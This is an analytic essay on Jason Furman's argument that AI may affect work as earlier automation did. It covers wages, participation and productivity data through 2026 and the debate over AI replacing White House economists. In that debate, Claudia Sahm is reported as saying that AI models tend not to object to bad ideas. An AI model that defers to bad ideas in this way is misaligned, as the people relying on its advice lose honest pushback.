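# Jason Furman on Whether Future Automation Will Resemble Past Automation

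## The chapter and its argument

Jason Furman is an American economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the White House body that advises the US president on economics, under Barack Obama. He served from August 2, 2013 to January 20, 2017, according to *Statements and Speeches of Jason Furman* in FRASER, the digital archive of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. After leaving government he joined the Harvard Kennedy School and wrote *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation...* (2019), a twelve-page chapter in a volume on the economics of artificial intelligence. In it he argues that AI may well affect work much as earlier technology did, and that this is only partly good news. Technical change in recent decades brought Americans large benefits, but it also contributed to wider inequality and to a fall in the share of people who work or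 look for work.

Furman made this case in public well before he wrote the chapter. On July 7, 2016, he gave a talk at New York University called "Is This Time Different?". The Washington Examiner's report on the talk, *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016), contains most of the later argument, including his rejection of a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. He spoke on the subject again at the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on December 12. Eight days later the White House released *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a report he had signed with four other senior officials. The chapter comes from a conference that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of academic economists, held on September 13–14, 2017. The University of Chicago Press published it in May 2019,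 on pages 317 to 328 of the conference volume. The chapter's data end in 2016, and Furman describes AI as it was in 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

### Unemployment and participation

Much of the argument depends on the difference between the unemployment rate and the labor force participation rate. The labor force consists of everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job, and the participation rate is the labor force as a share of the population. Someone who gives up looking for a job leaves the labor force, and so is no longer counted as unemployed.

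If 76 of 100 adults work, 4 are looking for work and 20 do neither, participation is 80 percent and unemployment is 4 out of 80, or 5 percent. If two of the four searchers then give up, unemployment falls to 2 out of 78, about 2.6 percent, although nobody has found a job. Of the two rates, only participation, which falls to 78 percent, shows that people have stopped looking for work.

In the slides for his December talk, *Is This Time Different?* (2016), Furman plotted US unemployment from 1901 to 2016 and described it as roughly trendless. He makes the same point in the chapter, writing that over long periods about 95 percent of Americans who want a job at a given moment can find one. Both statements leave out people who have stopped looking for work, so he can accept them and still worry.

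### Three positions and two pasts

Furman contrasts his view with two others. Some optimists hold that AI is no cause for alarm because it is like earlier technologies. People have feared for centuries that machines would replace them, but these optimists point out that the machines created new jobs and raised incomes. Other writers hold that AI is different because it replaces cognitive tasks, and that it could make much of human employment redundant. The pessimists among them expect mass joblessness, while the optimists expect unprecedented leisure. Furman agrees with the first group that AI resembles past technology, but denies that the resemblance is reassuring. He worries "that this time could be the same as what we have experienced" in recent decades.

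This works because "the past" can mean two things. One is the three centuries since the 1700s, during which most of the jobs people did then have disappeared and others that nobody could have imagined have replaced them. Furman knows this history well. His December slides showed alarmed headlines from 2016, 1980, 1960 and 1935 and ended with a reward poster about Luddite attacks near Leeds in 1812. The Harvard Crimson reported that he said at a panel in September 2017 that machines now do 90 percent of what humans did in 1900, and that new technologies create new kinds of jobs.

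The other past is roughly the last four decades in the United States, when the pay of high school graduates fell far behind that of college graduates and men in their prime working years kept leaving the labor force. Furman bases his conclusion on this shorter history. Its starting point varies, since his wage figures start in 1975 and his participation figures go back to the 1950s, but either period is about as long as a working life or longer. That length matters because a worker who loses a job at 40 gets little from an adjustment that takes two generations.

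An optimist could object that four decades in one country are a weak basis for a forecast, and that much besides technology changed during them. Furman concedes much of this, saying that globalization probably contributed to the fall in demand for less-skilled labor and that education and collective bargaining also affect relative wages. The recent past therefore shows that rapid innovation and bad outcomes for many workers can coincide for a long time. It is harder to determine how much of the damage technology caused, and the chapter does not estimate it.

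### The premises

Laid out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. In the long run, technical change has not produced lasting mass unemployment. New technology gives rise to new demands and new jobs, and wages adjust until nearly everyone who wants work finds it.
2. In recent decades, technical change in the United States has nonetheless contributed to wider inequality and lower participation.
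3. AI will probably push the same way, because the jobs that look easiest to automate are mostly those of low-paid, less educated workers.
4. Technology does not fix the outcome by itself. Other rich countries lived through similar technical change with smaller increases in inequality, so institutions and policies matter.
5. AI therefore strengthens the case for aims that policy should have anyway, such as better education, better job matching and more widely shared growth. It does not call for a new paradigm, such as replacing the safety net with a UBI.

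Furman's wording changed between the speech and the chapter. In July 2016, in a passage that the economist Brad DeLong (2016) reprinted in *Must-Read*, he said he saw "little reason to believe" that AI's economic impact would differ much from that of earlier technology. In the chapter he writes that *even if* AI resembles earlier waves of automation, the resemblance should not comfort anyone entirely. The conditional wording is safer because it accepts the optimists' premise for the sake of argument, and the concern still applies if AI turns out to be more disruptive than anything before it.

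Step 5, by contrast, advises keeping the existing direction of policy, which depends on AI being similar in fact, or at least not so different that premise 1 fails. If machines could do nearly everything that people do for pay, three centuries of new jobs would be a poor guide, and better training would not obviously help. A reader can therefore accept Furman's warning and still doubt his policy conclusion.

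There is also some strain between premises 2 and 4. The more of American inequality that American institutions explain, the less technology can explain, and the weaker the grounds for expecting AI to increase inequality. The most natural way to hold both premises is to say that technology puts pressure on workers and institutions determine how much of it they feel. Furman says roughly this when he writes that institutions "mediate" the effects of technology.

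### Too little automation

Before discussing the dangers, Furman claims that the problem up to then had been too little automation. He had gone further in the 2016 speech, saying that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it, according to DeLong's extract.

The evidence is labor productivity, which is output per hour of work. If machines were taking over jobs on a large scale, the same output would need far fewer hours and productivity would rise rapidly. Instead, measured productivity growth slowed in 35 of 36 advanced economies, and the average rate fell from 2.7 percent a year in 1996–2006 to 1.0 percent in 2006–2016. Output per hour doubles in about 26 years at the earlier rate and about 70 years at the later one.

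Furman accepts the common objection that the statistics miss much of what technology provides, especially free online services, and agrees that 1.0 percent is probably too low. But the 2.7 percent is too low as well, because the earlier decade brought the spread of the World Wide Web, with search, online shopping and email, and the mass adoption of cellphones. If the statistics understated annual growth by *a* points in the first decade and *b* points in the second, the true slowdown is (2.7 + *a*) − (1.0 + *b*), or 1.7 + *a* − *b*. Mismeasurement can explain the whole slowdown only if *b* is at least 1.7 points larger than *a*. As evidence that it was not, Furman cites work from 2016 by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf, and by Chad Syverson. Their findings include a productivity slowdown in industries whose output is easy to measure. This is a strong reply, because errors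 in measuring free apps cannot account for a slowdown in those industries.

Furman argues that growth was slow despite the excitement about robotics and AI because these technologies were still a tiny part of economic life compared with housing, retail, education and health, and improvements in those sectors were ordinary.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in a 2015 study of 17 countries that Furman cites, estimated that robots added an average of 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) between 1993 and 2007, a bit more than a tenth of all growth in those countries. The study period ends just as the productivity slowdown takes hold, and the estimate covers only industrial robots, so it is weak evidence about AI software. Furman's slides show world robot shipments rising from 121,000 units in 2010 to 229,000 in 2014, but productivity growth stayed low. Furman wrote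 in the slide's heading that robots had helped, but not enough to offset other forces.

The productivity figures count against the idea that automation was sweeping through the whole economy by 2016, but they are much weaker evidence about particular workers. A self-service checkout, one of Furman's own examples, can eliminate a cashier's job while adding almost nothing to national output per hour. Slow productivity growth is therefore compatible with real displacement. Furman's argument depends on this, because otherwise the figures would cast doubt on premise 2.

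### What AI could not do in 2017

When he wrote the chapter, Furman thought that AI had not yet had a large effect on the economy. The main recent advance was deep learning, in which networks of simple units learn patterns from data, but engineers had to customize it for each application. He saw less recent progress in areas such as logical reasoning, though he said deep learning might partly substitute for it. His examples of useful AI were fraud detection, web search and, soon, reading medical scans. People still had a substantial advantage in social intelligence, creativity and general intelligence. His example was translation, which machines did decently but nowhere near as well as a person who knew both languages, the cultural context and the author's intentions.

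Most of that is out of date. One general-purpose model now translates, writes software, analyzes data and reasons through long problems, without being custom-built for each task. AI systems solve open problems in mathematics. Furman describes the change in his essay *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (November 2026). He built a program that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours, and he rates the results as decent. He believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the CEA's staff of about 35 did when he ran it. He thinks AI under senior direction could easily do 95 percent of the job he held there as a junior staffer in the Clinton years.

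These are one man's judgments, and many of his friends and former colleagues disliked the claim when he first made it, but he knows both jobs from experience. He still reserves some tasks for people: meetings, briefing the president, testifying to Congress and talking to the press. Of the three human advantages he listed in 2017, only the social one remains much as he described it. The change is most relevant to premise 3, because the staff he now thinks AI could replace are economists who have doctorates or are working toward them, unlike the supermarket cashier.

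### Productivity and the AI boom in 2026

American productivity growth has recovered since Furman complained about it. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates are volatile, so the change over a full year is a better guide. That was 2.1 percent in the year to the same quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. From late 2019 to the end of 2025, productivity grew 2.2 percent a year, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in March. That is up from 1.5 percent a year in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but it only matches the average since 1947, and there is no sign yet of an explosion in growth.

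AI probably explains little of the pickup in productivity so far. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small and think the pickup likely reflects forces that predate generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which is close to the explanation Furman gave in 2017.

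Workers have not clearly shared in the recovery either. Pay was not keeping up with inflation in the autumn of 2026, according to Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026). The share of output that goes to workers as compensation was 53.8 percent at the end of 2025, the lowest in a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that begins in 1947. The chapter concerns gaps between groups of workers rather than labor's share of output, but the low share fits Furman's general point that the gains from productivity growth are not automatically shared.

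Furman's latest analysis, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), separates what AI adds to the economy's capacity to produce from what building AI adds to spending. He believes a small productivity gain is beginning to appear, but he calls the signs debatable and leaves them out of his calculation. Spending on data centers and the equipment inside them is about 2.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year.

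To estimate the effect, he used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the US economy, to compare the actual economy with one in which this investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra investment had reached 1.3 percent of GDP. About three quarters of it, or 1 percent of GDP, went on imports, which add nothing to US output, so the buildout alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Together with the accompanying stock market boom, which feeds consumer spending, it had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The added jobs come from spending by people and companies, so they are not evidence about whether AI replaces workers once it is in use.

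If the boom ended and the stock gains vanished, the same model implies a loss of about half a point of growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second, well short of a recession. Furman warns that this is just one model. He leaves open whether the boom is a bubble. In a conversation published a few days later in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), Furman said he would not be at all surprised if it were one, but was too humble to act on his own analysis.

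## Would workers keep their jobs only by accepting lower pay?

When employers use AI and need less of a group's labor, the effect on those workers depends on how wages respond. Furman uses this wage adjustment to explain why technology has not caused lasting mass unemployment. But the adjustment also worries him, since people may keep their jobs only "because we are willing to do them for lower wages."

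### How a fall in demand turns into a pay cut

Suppose that new software lets companies do the same work with fewer clerks, so that at any given wage they want 10 percent fewer of them. Two elasticities determine how much of this drop becomes lost jobs and how much becomes lower pay. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when the wage falls by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the job shrinks when the wage falls by 1 percent. Let the first be 1 and the second 0.25, and write *w* for the percentage change in the wage and *L* for the percentage change in employment:

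Demand: *L* = −10 − *w*

Supply: *L* = 0.25*w*

Both equations hold only when *w* is −8 and *L* is −2, so pay falls by 8 percent and employment by 2 percent. The clerks who leave have decided the job is not worth doing at the new wage, and some may drop out of the labor force.

If a contract or a fixed pay scale prevents wages from falling, *w* is zero and employment drops by the full 10 percent. The clerks who lose their jobs still want them at the old wage, so they are unemployed until they find other work. The group's total pay falls by about 10 percent, as it does when wages are flexible, but the tenth who lose their jobs bear the whole loss instead of sharing it with nearly everyone in the group.

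The split also depends on how easily people can refuse a pay cut. If the elasticity of supply were zero, because nobody could afford to stop working, pay would fall by 10 percent and nobody would leave. High employment after automation can therefore mean that workers had no better option. The example leaves out the new jobs that technology creates elsewhere. Clerks would lose less if they could move into those jobs at similar pay.

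### Four decades of relative wages

Furman offers evidence that this has already happened. In 1975, high school graduates earned over 70 percent as much as full-time, full-year workers with at least a college degree. By 2016, they earned just over 50 percent as much.

A drop from 70 to 50 is a relative loss of about 29 percent, but it does not show that high school graduates earned less in 2016 than in 1975. If their pay had stayed the same after inflation, a 40 percent raise for college graduates would have produced the same ratio. The share of American adults with a college degree also more than doubled over the period, so people who stopped at high school were a smaller and probably more disadvantaged part of the population in 2016 than in 1975.

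But the growing number of graduates also supports Furman's reading. A larger supply of college-educated workers should have lowered their relative pay. It rose instead, which suggests that employers' demand for them grew faster than the supply. Technology is the obvious possible cause, but economists have argued for decades about how much of the change it explains.

### Is technology the cause?

The White House report that Furman signed in 2016 cites an estimate by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They attributed about 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college-educated labor between 1970 and 1998 to changes in tasks, as employers needed less routine manual work and more non-routine thinking. The estimate covers only demand, and wages also depend on supply.

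Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tested the link between automation and wages in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They grouped American workers by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and measured how much each group had specialized in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. The most exposed groups had the worst wage growth. This pattern accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016, and it held when they controlled for declining union membership and rising market power. In their model, automation can change relative wages a great deal while raising productivity only modestly. That helps Furman's argument, which depends on technology having hurt some workers during years of slow productivity growth.

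Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer take the opposite view in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, March 2024). They argue that policy decisions gave employers too much power over typical workers, through changes such as the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. In their view, technology had little to do with sluggish wage growth, and talk of AI distracts from the real causes. If they are right, the clerks' pay could stagnate even if demand for clerks didn't fall, because their employer no longer had to pay them what they were worth to it.

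These accounts partly explain different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why some groups fell behind others, while Bivens and Zipperer focus mainly on slow wage growth for most workers. The case that technology is responsible is stronger for the gap between high school and college graduates, which Furman uses. But Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of 50 to 70 percent may be too high, because comparing groups can miss changes that weakened workers everywhere at once, and because weak unions may make it easier for companies to automate.

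Furman stands between the two camps because he blames both technology and institutions, but his evidence on institutions is less direct than it looks. He uses the share of income going to the top 1 percent to show that inequality rose more in the United States than in other advanced economies. Higher executive pay or investment income could raise that share without changing what a cashier earns relative to an accountant.

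### The gap after 2016

Furman's wage series ends in 2016, and the gap between high school and college graduates does not seem to have widened much since. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median full-time worker with only a high school diploma earned $692 a week in 2016, or 60 percent of the $1,156 that a worker with a bachelor's degree earned. In 2024 the figures were $930 and $1,543, again 60 percent. People without a high school diploma went from earning 44 percent of what bachelor's degree holders earned to 48 percent. The levels are not comparable with Furman's, because these figures are medians and leave out people with advanced degrees, but the direction is still informative.

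Low-paid workers made most of their gains after the pandemic. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that rapid wage growth among low earners had reversed about a third of the increase in the gap between high and low earners over the previous four decades. They attributed much of this to competition among employers. Jobs were plentiful, so young workers without degrees could quit for better pay, and their employers had to respond. The gains have since slowed. By mid-2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's wage tracker showed smaller raises for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid quarter.

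Technology kept advancing after 2020, so a strong labor market can evidently outweigh any pressure that technology puts on low wages, at least for a few years. This fits Furman's claim that technology does not determine the outcome. It also makes it harder to assume that AI will continue the decline seen between 1975 and 2016.

### Which jobs looked easiest to automate

Furman's forecast also depends on whose jobs AI can do. When he wrote, estimates of the share of jobs at risk ranged from 9 to about 50 percent, mainly because researchers disagreed about what to count.

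The high figure comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. In 2013 they asked AI experts which of 70 occupations machines could take over, then trained a statistical model on the answers and applied it to 702 occupations. They estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were in occupations with a high probability of automation. The chapter rounds this to 50. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn produced the low figure in 2016 for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They used a survey in which workers described what they did. Two people with the same job title often do different things, and many workers in occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as likely to be automated spent part of their time on tasks that machines could not do.

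In the White House report, the CEA estimated that self-driving technology threatened 60 to 100 percent of the jobs of transit and intercity bus drivers, but only 30 to 40 percent of school bus drivers' jobs, because someone still has to look after the children.

Both studies found that the risk fell mostly on less educated and lower-paid workers, so Furman does not need to choose between their estimates of 9 and 50 percent. Arntz and her colleagues found highly automatable skills in 44 percent of jobs held by people without a high school degree, compared with 1 percent for people with a bachelor's degree. The figure was 19 percent for high school graduates, the group in Furman's wage series. The gap between high school graduates and people with a bachelor's degree is smaller than the one he quotes, but still large.

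The comparison by wage is harder to interpret. The CEA sorted Frey and Osborne's occupations by hourly pay and got 83 percent for those paying under $20, 31 percent for those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent for those above $40. The White House report describes these numbers as shares of jobs in its text and chart title, but the chart itself is labeled "Median Probability of Automation, Percent." In the chapter, Furman writes of 83 percent of *occupations*, above a chart whose caption refers to probability. Frey and Osborne gave each occupation its own probability, so the figures are probably medians. That would mean half of the low-paid occupations had a probability of 83 percent or more. On either reading, the figures fall steeply as pay rises, but they don't support a forecast that 83 percent of low-paid jobs will disappear.

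This gradient differs from the pattern of earlier automation. Computers and factory machines were best at routine work, much of which was done by people in the middle of the pay scale, such as bookkeepers, clerks and some assembly-line workers. High-paid jobs needed judgment and creativity, while many low-paid jobs required dealing with customers face to face or adapting to new situations. Employment therefore shifted toward high-paid and low-paid jobs, which economists call polarization. Furman, citing work from 2013 and 2014, says this process appeared to have stopped. Based on the newer estimates, he thought automation would probably now put the most pressure on low-paid jobs, and he gives automated customer service lines as an early sign.

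This raises two difficulties. First, if automation used to hurt workers in the middle of the wage distribution and will now hurt those at the bottom, then AI is not quite "the same" as what came before, though Furman could reply that the change makes inequality worse. Second, his evidence that polarization had ended comes partly from *Don't Blame the Robots*, a 2013 paper in which John Schmitt, Heidi Shierholz and Lawrence Mishel doubted that automation explained rising wage inequality.

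### Generative AI and office work

Frey and Osborne assumed that machines would struggle with creative work, social intelligence and handling objects in cluttered places. Creative and social skills are common in well-paid jobs, so this assumption is a large part of why the estimated risk of automation fell as pay rose. AI has since advanced much faster at office work than at tasks such as cleaning a house.

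*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering its quality. The paper estimated that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent at least half. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, the reverse of what the CEA had found in 2016.

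Exposure to AI is a weak guide to job losses, since a worker who finishes a report in half the time may become more valuable. Evidence of actual harm is patchy. *The Bottom Rung*, by Policy Gradients, reports that postings for writing and coding work on one large freelancing platform fell by about 21 percent. JPMorgan researchers found that unemployment had risen markedly among graduates in exposed subjects such as computer engineering and graphic design, according to *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Across the economy, they found only a slight negative correlation between AI use and employment trends.

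### The dispute over the president's economists

Furman was slow to see a break with the past. In *Policies for the future of work should be based on its past* (2024), he wrote that work had changed "surprisingly little" in fifteen years, apart from the shift to working from home. In October 2026 he gave the best-known example of AI threatening highly educated workers. He told the Axios reporter Neil Irwin, for *AI economic research is getting really good* (2026), that if he ran the CEA today and had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI.

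His paper-writing program illustrates what he had in mind. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*, he recounted that one morning in November the program turned a sentence about Britain's minimum wage into 90 pages while he taught a class and had lunch.

Irwin (2026) collected the first replies in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, said that White House officials want to know how a data release fits the president's agenda and that day's trip to Iowa. He said AI is bad at gauging what the people in the room care about. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who had worked for Furman at the CEA, asked where senior economists would come from if nobody hired junior ones. Furman's own staff had gone on to found the Yale Budget Lab and run economic policy at the Treasury, and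 she wrote that no model does that.

In a Bloomberg Opinion column, which ifeng.com summarized, Sahm went further and argued that the most important part of the CEA's job is stopping bad ideas, and that AI models tend not to object to them. The Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo, while on the CEA staff in the 1960s, opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Staff on loan from universities or the Fed have less to lose by saying no than political appointees do, and in Sahm's experience they say it more often.

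She also described a project that began when the president asked why, seven years into a recovery, nearly half of Americans still could not come up with $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something. She said AI would have sped up the data work, but there was no existing answer for it to retrieve, so the team had to work one out together.

Furman responded on November 1 with his essay on how few people the CEA would now need. 凤凰网 describes this as a retreat, since he now spoke of keeping a skeleton staff. But he was describing a larger cut than before. Going from 35 people to ten removes 25 jobs, and he said his original figure of 20 may have understated the case. He regretted choosing an example that closed off the conversation, but he thought critics were denying real risks and pointed to a Stanford payroll study of young workers.

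Furman also argues that seniority and talent do not determine whose job is safe. AI could not have done the other 5 percent of his junior job in the Clinton years, which included fetching Joseph Stiglitz a new tie when he spilled something on his. The National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy, hires much the same kind of junior staff as the CEA. Furman thinks most of the council's junior staff are safer than even senior CEA economists, because they spend their time running meetings and building coalitions. A measure based on education or pay would not capture this difference, and he doubts that exposure measures do either.

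Sahm and Furman disagree mainly about what a president should want from advisers, and less about what AI can do. She accepts that AI could save time and catch errors, and he treats whether AI could replace people as a separate question from whether it should. Her point about training is the hardest for him to answer. An office that stops hiring junior staff saves their salaries immediately, but years later other employers have fewer experienced economists to hire.

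Casey Mulligan, who worked at the CEA in President Trump's first term, offered contrary evidence. He said in Irwin's report that he had built AI tools at two federal offices, and that both then needed more economists because demand for their work rose. As before, the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand. If AI doubles what each economist produces and halves the cost of an analysis, the office needs more economists only if demand for analyses more than doubles. That is plausible for an agency with a backlog of unanswered questions, but less so for the CEA, whose main customer is one president with limited time to read.

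The CEA also resembles the example in which wages cannot fall, because it uses government pay scales. A junior economist cannot easily keep the job by offering to work for 8 percent less, so a drop in demand leads to fewer positions. In private firms, where pay is more flexible, the same drop could lower starting salaries.

### If the skill gradient reverses

In the past, some technology hurt skilled workers most. In the 19th century, machines and less-skilled workers replaced artisans who had controlled a whole production process, and according to the White House report, inequality declined while output per hour rose. Some Luddites were well-paid weavers protecting a skilled trade.

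If AI did the same to college graduates, the wage gap that Furman worries about would narrow. Suppose demand for college graduates falls by 10 percent, with the same elasticities as for the clerks, and their pay drops by 8 percent. If high school graduates had been earning 50 percent as much and their own pay did not change, they would then earn about 54 percent as much. That would reverse about a fifth of the decline in their relative pay since 1975, but only because college graduates earned less.

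Autor describes a better way for the gap to close. On the podcast 3 Takeaways, he said that good tools could let nurse practitioners take on some of a doctor's work, which would bring more people into well-paid jobs. The result depends largely on how much expertise the work still requires. *Expertise, AI, and the Work of the Future* (Autor 2024) compares air traffic controllers with school crossing guards. Both prevent collisions, but the guards earn less than a quarter as much because almost any adult can do their job, while very few people can direct planes. If AI makes a skilled job somewhat easier to learn, more people can earn good money doing it, but if it makes the job so easy that anyone can do it, pay may fall to the crossing guard's level.

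A narrower pay gap between high school and college graduates would not guarantee less inequality overall. Displaced graduates could take jobs that high school graduates now hold and push down pay in those jobs. The pay gap could also widen between senior graduates who direct AI and beginners who used to do the work it now does. The White House report also raised the possibility of "superstar-biased" change, in which the gains go to a group far smaller than the highly skilled because a few companies dominate their markets.

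If AI hurt more educated workers more than less educated ones, that would undermine Furman's prediction that it will widen the gap between the two groups, as earlier technology did. His worry that people will keep their jobs only by accepting lower pay would remain, and it would apply to many of the graduates who benefited over the last forty years.

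## Falling participation and the cost of moving between jobs

Furman's second worry is that many people will stop working altogether. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 in the labor force fell from a peak of 98 percent in the 1950s to 89 percent in 2016. Most of the drop was among men with a high school degree or less, whose relative wages also fell. The unemployment rate can still be low, because it excludes the one prime-age man in nine who neither works nor looks for work.

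### Why Furman blames weaker demand

Because both pay and participation fell among less-skilled men, Furman infers that demand for their work weakened. When employers need fewer of these men, pay falls and some of them leave the workforce, as happened to the clerks in the earlier example. If the men had instead become less willing to work, perhaps because their wives earned more or disability benefits became easier to get, employers would have had to compete for those who remained, and their relative pay should have risen. Furman thinks automation may partly explain the weaker demand, with globalization likely contributing.

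The inference does not rule out that men also became less willing to work, as long as demand for their labor fell by more. Employers who gain power over their workers can also push pay down until some quit, even without any change in technology. And weaker demand could come from trade rather than automation, because Chinese imports and robots can eliminate the same factory jobs.

Furman's CEA examined the rival explanations in a June 2016 report on prime-age men. Between 1964 and 2015, participation fell from 97 to 83 percent among men with a high school degree or less, and from 98 to 94 percent among college graduates. Few of the men outside the labor force were living on a spouse's pay, because fewer than a quarter had a working wife, and that share had shrunk over fifty years. The share of prime-age men receiving disability insurance rose from 1 to 3 percent between 1967 and 2014, which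 the CEA thought could explain at most half a percentage point of the decline in participation. It also blamed rising incarceration, because a criminal record makes it harder to get hired.

The economists Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney later reviewed the research on why a smaller share of Americans had jobs in 2018 than in 1999. They ranked trade and industrial robots as the most important causes. Disability benefits mattered less, and prison records and higher minimum wages made modest contributions. Health is harder to rank because pain can keep a man from working, but years without work can also damage his health. Alan Krueger, who preceded Furman at the CEA, reported in 2017 that nearly half of prime-age men outside the labor force took pain medication every day.

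Technology is therefore a credible part of the explanation, though the robots in these studies are a much narrower technology than AI.

Furman uses men's participation as the guide for both sexes because changing social norms sharply raised women's participation in the second half of the 20th century. That rise outweighed, and so hid, any harm from technology. After it ended, women's participation fell for about fifteen years, mainly among those with a high school degree or less. Furman takes this as a sign that they were following the same pattern as men.

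Furman compares countries to show that technology does not determine labor force participation, just as it does not determine inequality. Participation among prime-age men also fell in most other rich countries, but in almost all of them it fell less steeply than in the United States. He suspects that American institutions do less to support work.

### The decline stopped

Furman warns that merely continuing the past trend, in which participation falls by "nearly 0.2" percentage points a year, would cause serious problems for millions of people. His figures imply a slower decline, since nine points over about six decades is about 0.15 a year. The yearly averages in the OECD's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* show the same pace, falling from 97.4 percent in 1955 to 88.5 percent in 2016. The decline is close to 0.2 points a year only when measured from around 1990.

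Furman also calls the decline steady, but it came in bursts:

| Period | Prime-age men's participation (percent) | Change per year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1965 | 97.4 to 96.7 | −0.07 |
| 1965–1975 | 96.7 to 94.4 | −0.23 |
| 1975–1989 | 94.4 to 93.7 | −0.05 |
| 1989–1995 | 93.7 to 91.6 | −0.35 |
| 1995–2000 | 91.6 to 91.6 | 0.00 |
| 2000–2014 | 91.6 to 88.2 | −0.25 |
| 2014–2024 | 88.2 to 89.3 | +0.11 |

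Each of the three periods of steep decline in participation included at least one recession. Between those periods participation barely changed, although computers kept spreading through offices and factories. A plausible explanation is that men lost jobs in recessions and many never returned to the workforce.

The last row fits Furman's projection poorly. If participation had kept falling by 0.2 points a year after 2016, it would have been about 87 percent in 2024, more than two points below the actual figure. The actual rate was 89.4 percent in June 2025, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, a monthly version of the series. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calculated that men's participation fell by 0.8 points between April 2006 and April 2026. At Furman's rate, it would have fallen by 4 points.

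Men have not recovered the earlier losses, however. Their participation rate was still 95 percent in 1973. Marketplace's *Why are so many men opting out of the labor force?* reported in November 2026 that a growing number of prime-age men were asking whether a job was worth looking for.

Women did much better. Their prime-age participation rose from about 74 percent in 2016 to 77.9 percent in 2024, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* for women. It reached a record 78.5 percent in March 2026, according to the National Partnership for Women & Families' *Women Are Back in the Labor Force. The Good News Ends There* (2026). The decline that Furman likened to men's has more than reversed. The prime-age rate for both sexes together was 83.7 percent in September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Participation Rate*. Early that year it had reached its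 highest level in nearly 25 years, according to Scheid's *'Prime-age' Americans in workforce rise to 25-year high as jobs picture darkens* (2026).

*The Employment Situation* (2026), the newest jobs report from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, shows that participation among people aged 16 and over fell from 62.5 percent in November 2025 to 61.8 percent a year later. Unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent over the same year, even though about 120,000 fewer people had jobs. The lower rate can mislead because it came from fewer people looking for work. But the overall participation rate includes retirees, so an aging population pulls it down. Among people aged 25 to 54, 80.7 percent had a job in November 2026, according to Berger (2026) in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*. That share is high by the standards of the past two decades.

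The trend Furman projected ended at about the time he described it. This suggests that a strong job market can draw people back into the labor force, and that extrapolating from the past is a poor way to forecast participation under AI. The earlier decline still did damage that lasted for most of many men's careers.

### A series of short runs

Furman calls the promise of new jobs largely a claim about *long-run equilibrium*, the state an economy reaches once wages, skills and employers have fully adjusted. The claim mostly leaves out the years of adjustment, when displaced workers may lack the training for the new jobs or live far from them.

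Economists call that period the short run because the economy has not yet reached equilibrium, however long that takes. Furman argues that it could last for decades. An economy could also go through a series of short runs, with each new technology arriving before workers have adjusted to the last. Large numbers of people would then be out of work throughout, even if the optimists' theory was always right about where the economy was heading.

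A simple formula shows how this can happen:

share out of work = share displaced each year × years each person spends out

If technology displaces 0.5 percent of workers a year and each needs two years to find another job, 1 percent are out of work at any time. If it displaces 2 percent a year and each needs four years, the share rises by two points a year until it reaches 8 percent. It then stays there for as long as the displacement continues, because as many people return to work each year as lose their jobs. The share remains at 8 percent even though every displaced worker eventually finds another job.

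The speed of AI also matters in this formula. Faster displacement puts more people out of work each year, and it probably keeps them out longer, because more people are competing for the same openings and training courses, and the jobs they move to may be automated next. In the example, displacement is four times as fast and the time out of work doubles, so the share out of work is eight times as large. Getting people back to work sooner reduces the share proportionally, so cutting the time out of work from four years to three would lower it from 8 to 6 percent.

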